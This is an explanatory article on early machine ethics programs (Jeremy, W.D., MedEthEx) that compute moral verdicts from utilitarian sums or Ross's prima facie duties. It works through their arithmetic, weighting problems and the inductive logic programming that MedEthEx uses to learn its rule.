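# Early machine ethics programs that calculate with utilitarian sums and prima facie duties

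## The two moral theories and the plan to program them

Machine ethics is research on making machines behave in ethically acceptable ways toward people. Computer ethics, by contrast, deals with how people use machines. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, began working on machine ethics in the early 2000s. From 2004 they and Chris Armen, a computer scientist at Amherst College, wrote small programs that take a description of a moral choice and compute which action is right. The first program, Jeremy, adds up expected pleasure and displeasure. W.D., MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth balance several duties that can conflict.

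*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives three aims for the work: to prevent harm from increasingly autonomous machines, to make ethical theory more precise, and to find a decision procedure for theories with several competing duties. All the programs depend on effect estimates, which are numbers or labels for how an action affects a person or a duty. The moral theories behind the programs provide rules for combining these estimates, or at least a list of what to estimate, but very little guidance on how to obtain them.

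### From Gips's proposal to GenEth

The idea of a program that reasons morally is older than these programs. James Gips (1991), a computer scientist at Boston College, asked in *Towards the Ethical Robot* how one might program a robot to behave ethically. A robot that judged actions by their results would need a description of the present situation, a way of generating possible actions, a way of predicting where each would lead, and a way of scoring the predicted outcomes. For the scoring Gips wrote a general formula:

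Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or goodness that person i gets, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. An egoist sets his own weight to 1 and everyone else's to 0, while a utilitarian weights everyone equally. Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in all such schemes, because nobody knew how to predict pleasure or well-being in amounts that could be added or even compared across people. He thought rule-based theories were more promising. He noted that philosophers commonly handle conflicts between rules by treating the rules as prima facie duties, and he suggested that an ethical robot might serve best as an adviser to humans. Gips built nothing himself, but he outlined much of what the Andersons later did.

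Their own work runs as follows:

- **2004.** The Andersons and Armen publish "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop in San Jose. Michael Anderson recalls, in an interview in Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), *Towards Moral Machines*, that most people then regarded the idea as science fiction.
- **2005.** AAAI, a professional society for artificial intelligence research, holds a symposium on machine ethics. The contents list from AAAI (2005) includes the team's paper on implementing two ethical theories, the ones behind Jeremy and W.D.
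- **2006.** MedEthEx advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment.
- **2007–2008.** EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when to report a refusal.
- **2014.** GenEth works out duties and principles in a dialogue with an ethicist.

### Four tests for a theory

The Andersons considered only action-based theories, which specify what to do in a dilemma. Other approaches, such as those that start from good character, leave the correct action less clear, and a program needs a principle it can apply. Anderson and colleagues list four qualities that a good theory of this kind should have:

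- **Consistency:** it never makes the same act, in the same circumstances, both right and wrong.
- **Completeness:** it yields an answer in any ethical dilemma.
- **Practicality:** people can follow it.
- **Agreement with intuition:** what it requires and forbids matches the intuitions of expert ethicists.

The last of these gives ethicists a good deal of power. A theory can pass the other three and still fail because ethicists dislike its verdicts. In the later programs, ethicists' own verdicts are also the examples from which the machine learns.

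### Bentham's arithmetic

Hedonistic act utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the available act likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) explain that it was ideal for a first attempt at programming a moral theory because its founder, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, described it as "moral arithmetic".

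Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, set out the calculation. Seven circumstances determine the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, its certainty, its nearness in time, its fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind follows), its purity (the chance that the opposite kind does not follow) and its extent (the number of people it reaches). To assess an act, one adds up the value of every pleasure it seems likely to bring one person, immediately and later, and subtracts the value of every pain. One then repeats this for each other person affected and combines the results into an overall balance. Bentham did not expect anyone to complete this procedure before every moral judgment, but he thought people should keep it in view, and that their reasoning would be more exact the more closely it followed the procedure.

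Bentham said much more about how to add figures for pleasure than about where a figure for intensity would come from. He defended his method by comparing it with the way people value land, which takes account of how long the owner will hold it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. But he conceded that people valuing land never think about the intensity of the pleasures it will give, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

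The theory does well up to a point by the Andersons' tests. It is consistent and complete (if two acts tie, both are right), and it can be made practical. Anderson and colleagues think a machine might follow it better than a person does, because a machine can calculate strictly where people only estimate, can be impartial, and can consider every available action. They add the condition that the machine has the same data a person would need, which would have to include everything Bentham left unspecified.

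Utilitarianism can conflict with moral intuition. In some cases it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists think is wrong. It also has difficulty with justice. Anderson and Anderson point out in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that what people deserve depends on how they have behaved in the past, whereas the theory considers only future consequences.

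### Ross's prima facie duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross objected to any theory with a single master principle. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that if the only duty is to produce good, other people matter morally only as possible beneficiaries. He held that people are also related as promiser and promisee, debtor and creditor, or parent and child, and that each of these relations creates its own obligation. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who has received no promise, and that the two acts are otherwise equal in value. A theory that maximises good requires breaking the promise, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify doing so. He added in a footnote that goodness does come in definite amounts, but that nobody can measure it exactly with any confidence.

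In place of the single principle Ross put a list of prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger obligation overrides it in the case at hand. Ross apologised for the term, since "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out false, and he meant a real feature of the situation. Someone who breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress may be acting rightly. The promise still counts, though, and the promiser should feel some compunction and make it up to the other person somehow. Ross's list has seven entries:

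- **Fidelity:** keeping promises, including implicit ones such as the undertaking not to lie.
- **Reparation:** making good the wrongs one has done.
- **Gratitude:** returning services that others have done for one.
- **Justice:** bringing the distribution of happiness into line with merit.
- **Beneficence:** improving the condition of other people.
- **Self-improvement:** improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
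- **Non-maleficence:** not injuring others.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final. Later in the same chapter he brought justice and self-improvement under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic duties where the Andersons list seven. The Andersons also reword some entries. Ross's non-maleficence is a duty not to injure, but Anderson and colleagues describe it as acting so as to cause the least harm, which turns a prohibition into a quantity that a program can grade.

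Ross held that non-maleficence binds more strictly than beneficence. For example, one should not in general steal from one person to give alms to another. He also gave a great deal of weight to keeping promises, making reparation and showing gratitude. Beyond that, he saw no general rules for ranking the duties.

Ross thought it self-evident, like an axiom of mathematics, that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act. But he thought nobody could deduce from the list of duties whether a particular act is right on the whole, because nearly every act has some features that count for it and others that count against it, and no principle fixes how these combine. He compared the problem to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. A critic does not reach an overall opinion of it by logical steps from its separate merits and defects. We must rely on a considered judgment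 of the case, which Ross called "highly fallible, but it is the only guide we have to our duty". He pointed out that utilitarians face the same difficulty, since one who values both knowledge and pleasure must sometimes choose between them and has only an opinion to go on.

Many philosophers have found this unsatisfying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no reasonable criteria for weighing them is only "half a conception". The Andersons agree and give an everyday example. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clear their gutters today. As you leave, a friend rings to say that her car has broken down and she needs a lift, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to help your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence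 is a reason to help either. Some people will have no intuition about which duty should take priority, others will have conflicting intuitions, and many will choose whichever duty happens to suit them.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Ross's theory can fail all four tests without a decision procedure. One duty can make an act right while another makes it wrong, which they count as inconsistency. The theory gives no single answer in such a case, so it is also incomplete and impractical. And because people can rationalise their choices, it may allow acts that an expert would condemn.

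The charge that Ross's theory is inconsistent seems hasty. Ross distinguished what counts for or against an act from whether the act is right on the whole, and an act can have some features that count for it and others that count against it without contradiction. He compared these features to several forces acting on one body. Incompleteness is the more serious charge, at least for a programmer, because a computer has no trained moral perception to fall back on when duties conflict. Ross deliberately gave no procedure for resolving such conflicts because he thought that ethics contains no such rule. The Andersons thought that one was implicit in the judgments of experts and that a machine could extract it.

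### Four principles for medicine

The Andersons looked for that rule first in medicine, where ethicists agree more often than elsewhere. They used the theory of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* appeared in 1979. The theory has four principles: beneficence, or promoting the patient's welfare; non-maleficence, or not harming the patient; justice; and respect for autonomy. All but the last are on Ross's list. Respect for autonomy reflects a move away from professionals deciding on the patient's behalf.

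Anderson and colleagues set three conditions for a fully autonomous decision. The patient must understand the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. The patient must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money. Finally, the patient must be sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears. Beauchamp and Childress, like Ross, give no procedure for cases in which their principles conflict.

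### Learning a rule from agreed cases

The Andersons took their method from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a procedure of drawing principles from judgments about particular cases, testing them on new cases and revising them. Anderson and colleagues begin by collecting dilemmas in which the duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer. A machine-learning program then generalises from these dilemmas to a decision principle, a rule that determines which of two actions is ethically better. The researchers test the principle on further cases and refine it wherever it differs from the ethicists' judgment.

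Ross also treated the moral convictions of thoughtful and educated people as the data of ethics, but he doubted that anyone could derive a general rule for ranking duties from them. The method is also limited because the program can learn only where the experts agree. Anderson and Anderson accept this limit and say that machines should probably not act at all in matters on which ethicists have reached no consensus.

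### Why the programs give advice

A machine can behave well without containing any ethical principles. The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, calls such a machine an implicit ethical agent. His examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and an aircraft device that warns the pilot of a collision. Their designers built the safeguards into the hardware or programming. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do in a variety of situations, including those where principles conflict. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. He also describes ethical impact agents, whose actions merely have ethical consequences (such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time), and full ethical agents, which have consciousness,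 intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The Andersons set out to build explicit ethical agents, which can cite the principles behind their choices for people to assess. Moor thought that examining a robot's justifications would be the most convincing way to judge its competence, because people often disagree about the right answer.

An explicit agent need not act on its own conclusions, and the Andersons started with programs that only advise people. Anderson and colleagues describe their reasons as pragmatic. The task is smaller because an adviser can serve a small group of users in limited circumstances. The public will probably accept an adviser more readily than a machine that acts, because a human still decides whether to follow the recommendation. Where the experts have no agreed answer, the program can leave the decision to the user.

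Getting the information needed for an ethical judgment is hard for artificial intelligence in general, but a program that advises a nurse or doctor can ask that person for it. This made the early programs feasible. It also left much of the moral assessment to the user, who has to decide how severe a harm is, or whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, before the program can calculate anything.

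## Jeremy and W.D., the first two programs

Jeremy and W.D. are named after Jeremy Bentham and W. D. Ross. Both programs do simple arithmetic on a user's estimates of what each action would bring about. For Jeremy, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get, and for W.D., how far each action would satisfy or violate each of Ross's duties.

### How Jeremy calculates

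Anderson and colleagues describe Jeremy as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism "with simplified input requirements". The user types a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then picks one of five labels for the amount of pleasure or displeasure that person would get, and one of three labels for how likely this is. The same entries follow for every other person the action affects, and then for every other action under consideration. Each label stands for a number:

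| Pleasure label | Value | Likelihood label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Not pleasurable or displeasurable | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | -1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | -2 | | |

For each person, Jeremy multiplies the pleasure value by the likelihood value. It then adds the products for everyone the action affects:

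Net pleasure of an action = Σ (pleasure × likelihood)

This is Gips's formula with a weight of 1 for every person and an allowance for uncertainty. The program displays the action or actions with the highest total.

As an invented example, suppose a drummer is deciding whether to practise tonight or tomorrow. The only other person affected is a neighbour, who may be out tonight and will certainly be out tomorrow.

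| Action | Drummer | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise tonight | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | -2 × 0.5 = -1.0 | -0.2 |
| Wait until tomorrow | -1 × 0.8 = -0.8 | 0 | -0.8 |

Jeremy would recommend practising tonight, since -0.2 is higher than -0.8. Practising produces more displeasure than pleasure overall, and it is right only because the alternative is worse. If the neighbour is very likely to be at home tonight, her product becomes -1.6 and the total for practising falls to -0.8. The two actions then tie, and Jeremy displays both.

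Jeremy's input screen covers only part of Bentham's procedure. Of his seven circumstances, the user enters intensity and certainty as labels and extent as the number of people affected. Duration, nearness in time, fecundity and purity have no separate inputs, so the user must ignore them or allow for them when choosing a pleasure label. Bentham also wanted separate sums for each person's pleasures and pains, but in Jeremy someone who would enjoy a party and regret it the next morning gets one label for the whole experience. Because the highest likelihood value is 0.8, an effect that is certain counts no more than one that is very likely, and one person can raise or lower a total by at most 1.6.

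### Adding duration

The Andersons later published a version of the formula that includes duration:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Intensity again runs from 2 to -2, and duration might be a number of days. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) describes Jeremy itself this way, with the user estimating all three quantities.

Counting duration can change which action is better. Suppose one action would very likely be very displeasurable for one person for a day, and another would very likely be somewhat displeasurable for someone else for ten days. Without duration, the totals are -1.6 and -0.8, so the second action is better, but with duration they are -1.6 and -8, which makes the first better. Counting duration also removes the limit on how much the effect on one person can add to or subtract from the total. A mild effect that lasts long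 enough can outweigh severe but brief effects on many people, as Bentham's theory implies.

### Killing one person to save five

The Andersons' standard objection to utilitarianism is that it would permit killing one person to save five. They do not print the calculation, but it can be done with Jeremy's published values. Death could count as very displeasurable, survival as very pleasurable, and every effect as very likely.

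| Action | The one | The five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the one | -2 × 0.8 = -1.6 | 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Refrain | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 5 × -2 × 0.8 = -8.0 | -6.4 |

Jeremy recommends the killing by a wide margin. The Andersons describe the victim as unimportant and the other five as important, but these descriptions don't affect the sum, since everyone counts equally. Jeremy would also recommend killing one person to save two, which scores 1.6 against -1.6 for refraining. Killing one to save one produces a tie at zero, so the program would display both actions as right.

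A utilitarian might reply that the user should also enter the relatives and bystanders whom the killing horrifies. Suppose each of them is very likely to find the killing very displeasurable and is unaffected by refraining. Each then lowers the total for killing by 1.6, so eight such people make the two totals equal and a ninth reverses the verdict. This reply is not very satisfying. The program would forbid the killing because nine onlookers are upset. It would also count each onlooker's distress as heavily as the victim's death, since the scale has no label worse than "very displeasurable", and the sum would still leave out the victim's right not to be killed.

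In the version with duration, suppose the victim has fifty years to live, each of the five has only eight, and the user enters these years as the duration of each effect. Killing then scores -(2 × 50 × 0.8) = -80 for the victim and 5 × 2 × 8 × 0.8 = 64 for the five, a total of -16, while refraining scores 16. Jeremy would now recommend sparing the victim, but only because the victim has more years of pleasure to lose than the five have combined.

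Goodall finds a similar problem in road traffic. He suggests that an automated vehicle could use Jeremy's formula with safety, or the inverse of damage costs, in place of pleasure, and take intensity, duration and probability from crash models. But a vehicle that minimised expected costs would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes a costly brain injury less likely. Riders who protect themselves would consistently bear more of the risk. Goodall objects that utilitarianism maximises the collective benefit without regard to how it is shared or how much harm a single person may bear.

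Jeremy applies the theory correctly, so these verdicts are not programming errors. The Andersons concluded that the theory itself was at fault because it conflicted with intuition, which was their test. Anderson and colleagues write that the utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill made a "heroic attempt" to bring justice under the utilitarian principle, but that ethicists generally still think the theory allows violations of individual rights whenever these produce the best results overall.

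The weight of this argument depends on how much authority the intuitions have. A committed utilitarian could accept the verdict and reject intuition as a test. The Andersons treated the intuitions of ethicists as the final authority, so the case was decisive for them.

Jeremy contributed little to the argument, since philosophers had raised such cases against utilitarianism long before anyone programmed it, and the calculation takes a minute by hand. Anderson and Anderson hoped that programming would force researchers to examine the details of applying a theory, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest". Jeremy is a modest example of this. To build it, its designers had to decide how many degrees of pleasure there are, what number "very likely" stands for, and whether duration counts, none of which Bentham specified precisely.

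### The claimed advantages of a machine

The Andersons argued that a machine would follow hedonistic act utilitarianism better than a person because it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider more of the options. They suggested that an advisory program could prompt its user to think of further options and consider how each would affect everyone concerned. They added that speed would matter for people such as presidents and heads of large corporations, whose decisions affect so many others that the calculation could take a person a very long time.

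The Andersons argued for these advantages but did not test them by giving people and Jeremy the same dilemmas and comparing the results. Anderson and colleagues made the claim for "an ideal version of a system such as" Jeremy, and the actual program had the advantages only in part. Its arithmetic was exact, but it compared only the actions that the user had thought to list. It was impartial in giving each person's number the same weight, but it could not stop a user from choosing a more generous label for a friend than for a stranger, or from leaving the stranger out.

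The argument from speed has another difficulty, because Jeremy needs two labels for each person under each action. A decision with ten options that affects a thousand people would require 20,000 labels, and choosing them would take far longer than adding them up. A machine would save much time only if it could also choose the labels.

Looking back in 2011, Anderson and Anderson say their early work showed that a program can compute the ethically correct action in a dilemma by using a well-known ethical theory. "Correct" here can only mean correct according to that theory, which they go on to reject. Jeremy therefore showed that someone could turn hedonistic act utilitarianism into a working procedure, but not that the program gave good advice or that people who used it made better decisions.

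### W.D. and the weighing of duties

W.D. replaces Jeremy's single total of pleasure with Ross's list of duties, which Anderson and colleagues see as combining the best parts of simpler theories. They regard fidelity, reparation, gratitude and justice as Kantian in spirit, meaning that these duties do not rest on producing good results. Beneficence and non-maleficence come from utilitarianism, but Ross separated the good an act does from the harm it causes, while in Jeremy's total one can cancel the other. Self-improvement preserves what is sound in ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, by recognising a special duty to oneself.

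The Andersons presented W.D. in 2004. According to Tolmeijer (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, the user has to describe the situation by giving values to the satisfaction and violation of the duties under each possible action. The program then selects the action with the highest weighted sum of duty satisfaction. In symbols:

Score of an action = Σ (weight of duty × duty value)

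A duty value is a number that shows how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. In the Andersons' later programs, it is usually an integer from -2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction), with 0 meaning that the action does not affect the duty. A duty's weight represents its importance and stays the same across cases.

W.D. adds up values for duties, whereas Jeremy adds up values for people. Anderson and colleagues say that their later work kept one aspect of utilitarianism, in that intensity, duration and the number of people affected all help determine how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. They combined these factors into a single level, which makes the user's task shorter but harder. In Jeremy, saving fifty people counts for ten times as much as saving five, but on a scale that stops at +2, a user may have to give both actions the same value for beneficence.

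### The promise and the stranded friend

The Andersons' gutters example shows what the extra duties add. In it, a promise to your parents conflicts with a favour you owe a stranded friend. The Andersons give no numbers, so the scores that follow are illustrative.

Jeremy would count only how pleasant each outcome is. Suppose each of your parents would find clean gutters today somewhat pleasurable but would not mind waiting until tomorrow. Your friend would find the lift very pleasurable and a long wait by the road very displeasurable. If all these effects are very likely, clearing the gutters scores 0.8 + 0.8 - 1.6 = 0 and collecting your friend scores 0 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.6, so Jeremy recommends collecting your friend. The sum would not change if you had promised nothing and owed her nothing, as long as everyone's feelings stayed the same.

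In W.D. the promise and the favour count in their own right. The table gives possible values for the three duties involved, and the other duties have a value of 0. The last column is the duty differential, the value for clearing the gutters minus the value for collecting your friend.

| Duty | Clear the gutters | Collect your friend | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | +2 | -2 | +4 |
| Gratitude | -1 | +1 | -2 |
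| Beneficence | +1 | +2 | -1 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **2** | **1** | **+1** |

With a weight of 1 for every duty, clearing the gutters wins by 2 to 1. Now double the weight of gratitude. Clearing the gutters scores 2 - 2 + 1 = 1 and collecting your friend scores -2 + 2 + 2 = 2, so the verdict changes although nothing about the situation has. More generally, if f, g and b are the weights of fidelity, gratitude and beneficence, you should keep your promise only if

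4f > 2g + b

With equal weights, this becomes 4 > 3. Lowering the weight of fidelity from 1 to 0.7 is enough to change the decision to going to your friend, because 2.8 is less than 3.

Ross's theory does not fix these weights. The Andersons had complained that people could use Ross's appeal to judgment to rationalise whatever they wanted to do. A user who chooses the weights can do the same by trying different ones until the program recommends the option they want. W.D. would avoid this problem only if something other than the user's preference set the weights.

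### What separate duties do for the victim

W.D. can avoid Jeremy's recommendation to kill one person to save five because it scores harm and benefit separately. Anderson and colleagues make non-maleficence stronger than beneficence for this reason. Suppose, again for illustration, that killing the one person scores -2 for non-maleficence and +2 for beneficence, while refraining scores +2 and -2. With equal weights, both actions total 0. If non-maleficence has twice the weight of beneficence, killing scores -4 + 2 = -2 and refraining scores 4 - 2 = 2, so the program recommends refraining.

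The result depends on how the user understands non-maleficence. Someone who refrains from killing injures nobody, so refraining satisfies the duty as Ross framed it. But under the Andersons' wording, which requires the least harm, a user might reason that refraining leads to five deaths and enter -2 for that action too. With the same weights, killing still scores -2, but refraining scores -4 - 2 = -6, so W.D. recommends killing. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether allowing a death is as bad as causing one. The user has to settle that question when entering the duty values, and adjusting the weights afterwards cannot correct the answer.

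### From weights to learned rules

A program could derive the weights from cases on which ethicists agree, so the user would not have to choose them. If ethicists agree that you should collect your friend, the weights must satisfy 4f < 2g + b. Each further case they agree on adds another such condition, and the program can search for weights that meet all of them.

Goodall describes a later model that works in roughly this way. Researchers funded by the US Army built the Metric of Evil, a program that compares the morality of two actions on a battlefield. It adds up the evil of each consequence, taking account of high and low estimates, confidence intervals and whether the harm was intentional. A panel of experts rates a set of test cases, and the developers adjust the weight of each type of consequence until the program's output matches the ratings. The program gives its user no evidence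 for its conclusion.

Accounts of W.D. differ on what it learned. In a survey, Tolmeijer classifies its technique as optimisation, in which a fixed formula gives each action a value and the program picks the best, but also counts W.D. as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches. Jeremy is purely top-down because it applies a theory chosen in advance. The hybrid label suggests that the 2004 version of W.D. already learned something from cases or feedback, most likely the weights.

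Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) instead write in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that the Andersons implemented W.D. with inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples. On this account, the program learns the relation "supersedes", which holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. Goodall also writes that the Andersons trained W.D. He describes cases with integer scores for how far an action adheres to or violates each duty, and expert judgment used to calibrate the program's assessments. The program outputs whether an action is right or wrong and which principles mattered most in the decision.

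These descriptions are compatible if the Andersons changed the method soon after 2004, as their later writing suggests. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues wrote that linear weights are not expressive enough to capture the relationships between duties, and cited their own work from 2005. They had presented their implementations of the two theories at the AAAI symposium that year. Most likely, W.D. began with a weighted sum in 2004 and the Andersons had replaced it with learned rules by 2005.

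Dyoub and colleagues attribute both methods to MedEthEx and EthEl, saying that these programs compute a weighted sum of duty satisfaction and also learn the "supersedes" relation. But the Andersons' own description of MedEthEx contains no weighted sum. The rules MedEthEx learns set minimum values for the duty differentials, and an action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in any one rule.

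Anderson and colleagues gave up weights because they did not know how the duties were related. They asked whether the duties form a partial order, in which some duties are not ranked against each other. They also asked whether the relations are transitive, so that if A outranks B and B outranks C, A must outrank C. Finally, they asked whether some groups of duties behave differently from others. A weighted sum settles some of these questions in advance because it gives every action a single number, which makes any two actions comparable and their ranking always transitive.

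Fixed weights also make duties trade off at a constant rate. If fidelity and gratitude have equal weights, one extra point of gratitude always makes up for one lost point of fidelity, whether the promise was trivial or solemn and whatever other duties are at stake. Ross would have objected, since he thought the balance between duties had to be judged afresh in each case. Learned rules can include thresholds, so that a serious violation of one duty settles the matter regardless of small gains in others.

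Weights may still be useful. Tolmeijer describes a later model by Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn in which an agent has duties of autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence, each with its own weight. Its developers later extended the model to match judges' decisions in medical ethics cases. The Andersons object that weights cannot express every relationship that might hold between duties, but whether ethicists' agreed verdicts require more than weights depends on the cases.

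W.D. was a working prototype that could compare actions by several of Ross's duties at once. Tolmeijer lists no evaluation of it, whether by trial with experts or ordinary users, formal proof, or informal assessment by example. More than half of the publications in the survey offered either an informal evaluation or none. The Andersons' conclusion about linear weights influenced their later work more than any of the program's outputs did. When they turned to medicine, they kept the duty values and used ILP to learn how the duties should be balanced.

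## How MedEthEx learned when to challenge a patient's refusal

MedEthEx, short for Medical Ethics Expert, advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The team described the program in two 2006 publications, the conference paper *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) and the journal article in which Anderson and colleagues also described Jeremy.

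A health care worker should not challenge a patient's autonomy unnecessarily, but may have good reason to doubt that the refusal is fully the patient's own. Three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles apply to this choice: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The team left justice for later work.

A competent patient's refusal may not be fully autonomous. He may refuse because he is in pain or believes a false rumour, and such refusals make the dilemma hard. To decide the right answers in particular cases, the team relied on *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and on its own ethicist, whose views it took to reflect a general consensus.

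According to Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on their book, Buchanan and Brock treat competence as a threshold, so a person either can make a given decision or needs someone else to make it. They also hold that the threshold should rise with the risk, so that refusing a life-sustaining treatment takes more capacity than agreeing to it. MedEthEx assumes that the patient is competent. A worker who follows Buchanan and Brock will therefore have already considered the danger of the refusal when judging competence, before entering it in the program as a harm.

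### Turning a refusal into numbers

Each action gets a duty value for each of the three duties. With only one dilemma to cover, the team could give every number a specific meaning:

| Value | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will likely prevent severe harm | This action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker accepts a decision that he or she believes is fully autonomous |
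| +1 | This action will likely prevent some harm | This action will likely improve it somewhat | The worker accepts a decision that he or she believes is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | This action is unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| -1 | This action will likely cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
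| -2 | This action will likely cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | Not used |

Respect for autonomy never takes the value 0, because a refusal always involves it. It also never takes -2, which stands for a strong violation. Anderson and Anderson explain that a strong violation would mean forcing something on the patient, which is not an option in this dilemma.

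In all the published cases, the harm and benefit values for the two actions are equal and opposite. If trying again gets +2 for non-maleficence, accepting the refusal gets -2. Three judgments therefore determine each case: how much harm the treatment would prevent (none, some or severe), how much benefit it would bring (none, some or significant), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

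The coding also scores trying again as if it were giving the treatment. Trying again gets +2 when the treatment would prevent severe harm, even though the patient may well refuse a second time. MedEthEx lacks the separate label for likelihood that Jeremy had, so a worker who expects the second attempt to fail can only account for this by choosing a lower duty value.

Anderson and Anderson give an example. A patient's long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication, so he refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent some complications of his illness. The complications are unlikely to be severe, and he understands the consequences of refusing. The last column gives the duty differentials, accepting minus trying again:

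| Duty | Accept | Try again | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | -1 | +1 | -2 |
| Beneficence | -1 | +1 | -2 |
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | -1 | +3 |

A positive differential favours accepting the patient's decision and a negative one favours trying again to change it. Two duties favour trying again and one favours accepting, but medical ethicists would say that the doctor should accept the decision. If the program compares the actions in the opposite order, the differentials change from -2, -2 and +3 to +2, +2 and -3.

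### Learning from positive and negative examples

An ILP program learns a general rule from examples of a relation. It needs positive examples (where the relation holds), negative examples (where it does not), and usually some background facts. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates this with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Only Alice and Claire enjoy Lego.

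A rule "covers" an example if it implies that the relation holds there. The program looks for a rule that covers only Alice. "Everyone is happy" is too general because it covers all four people. "Anyone who enjoys Lego is happy" still wrongly covers Claire. "Anyone who builds Lego for a living and enjoys it is happy" covers only Alice. This is a top-down search, which starts with a rule that covers too much and narrows it, while a bottom-up search widens a rule that covers too little.

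Cropper and Dumančić note that ILP can learn from very few examples, sometimes just one, and that people can read the rules it produces. Both features suited the Andersons, who had few cases with agreed answers and wanted a principle that ethicists could inspect.

MedEthEx learns a relation called "supersedes", which means "is ethically preferable to". During training, an ethicist describes a case, chooses a level for each duty under each of two actions, and says which action is right. The case is a positive example when the right action is placed first, and the program swaps the two actions to create a negative example.

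This way of making negative examples requires a definite verdict on each case. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that MedEthEx cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. If one ethicist would accept a refusal that another would challenge, each one's positive example is the other's negative example, and no rule can both cover and exclude the same example. The team avoided this problem by using only cases on which ethicists agreed.

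### Narrowing the rule

MedEthEx learns rules made of clauses, and an action meets a clause if it reaches the clause's minimum for all three duty differentials. Duty values run from -2 to +2, so no differential can be lower than -4, and a minimum of -4 excludes nothing. The most general rule sets every minimum to -4. Under that rule, every action supersedes every other, so the rule covers all the negative examples as well as the positive ones. The program has to raise the minimums until no negative example meets them, while keeping every positive example covered.

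Anderson and Anderson (2013), in *GENETH*, a paper on their later program, explain the procedure with a single duty that an action can satisfy (+1), violate (-1) or leave unaffected (0). In the training case, the right action satisfies the duty and the wrong one violates it. The differential is therefore +2 in the positive example and -2 in the negative one. The program starts with

differential ≥ -2

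which covers both examples. It raises the minimum by one:

differential ≥ -1

This rule covers the positive example and excludes the negative one, so the program can stop. It also correctly handles cases where an action that satisfies the duty competes with one that leaves it unaffected. A stricter rule requiring a differential of exactly 2 would fit the training case too, but it would give no answer in those cases.

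The looser rule also gives a wrong result when both actions satisfy the duty equally. The differential is then 0, which is above the minimum, so each action supersedes the other. An ethicist would have to enter such a case as a negative example. The program would then raise the minimum to 1, and an action would have to do better on the duty to be preferable. In *GENETH* the Andersons therefore call the answers to untested cases provisional.

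When there are several duties, a single clause may not cover all the positive examples without also covering a negative one. The program then adds another clause, and one action supersedes another if it meets any clause in the list. According to Bratko's *Refining Complete Hypotheses in ILP* (1999), most ILP systems build their rules clause by clause in this way. They are also typically greedy, adding whichever clause looks best at the time without checking whether a different choice would lead to a better set. Bratko lists unnecessarily long rules among the typical results.

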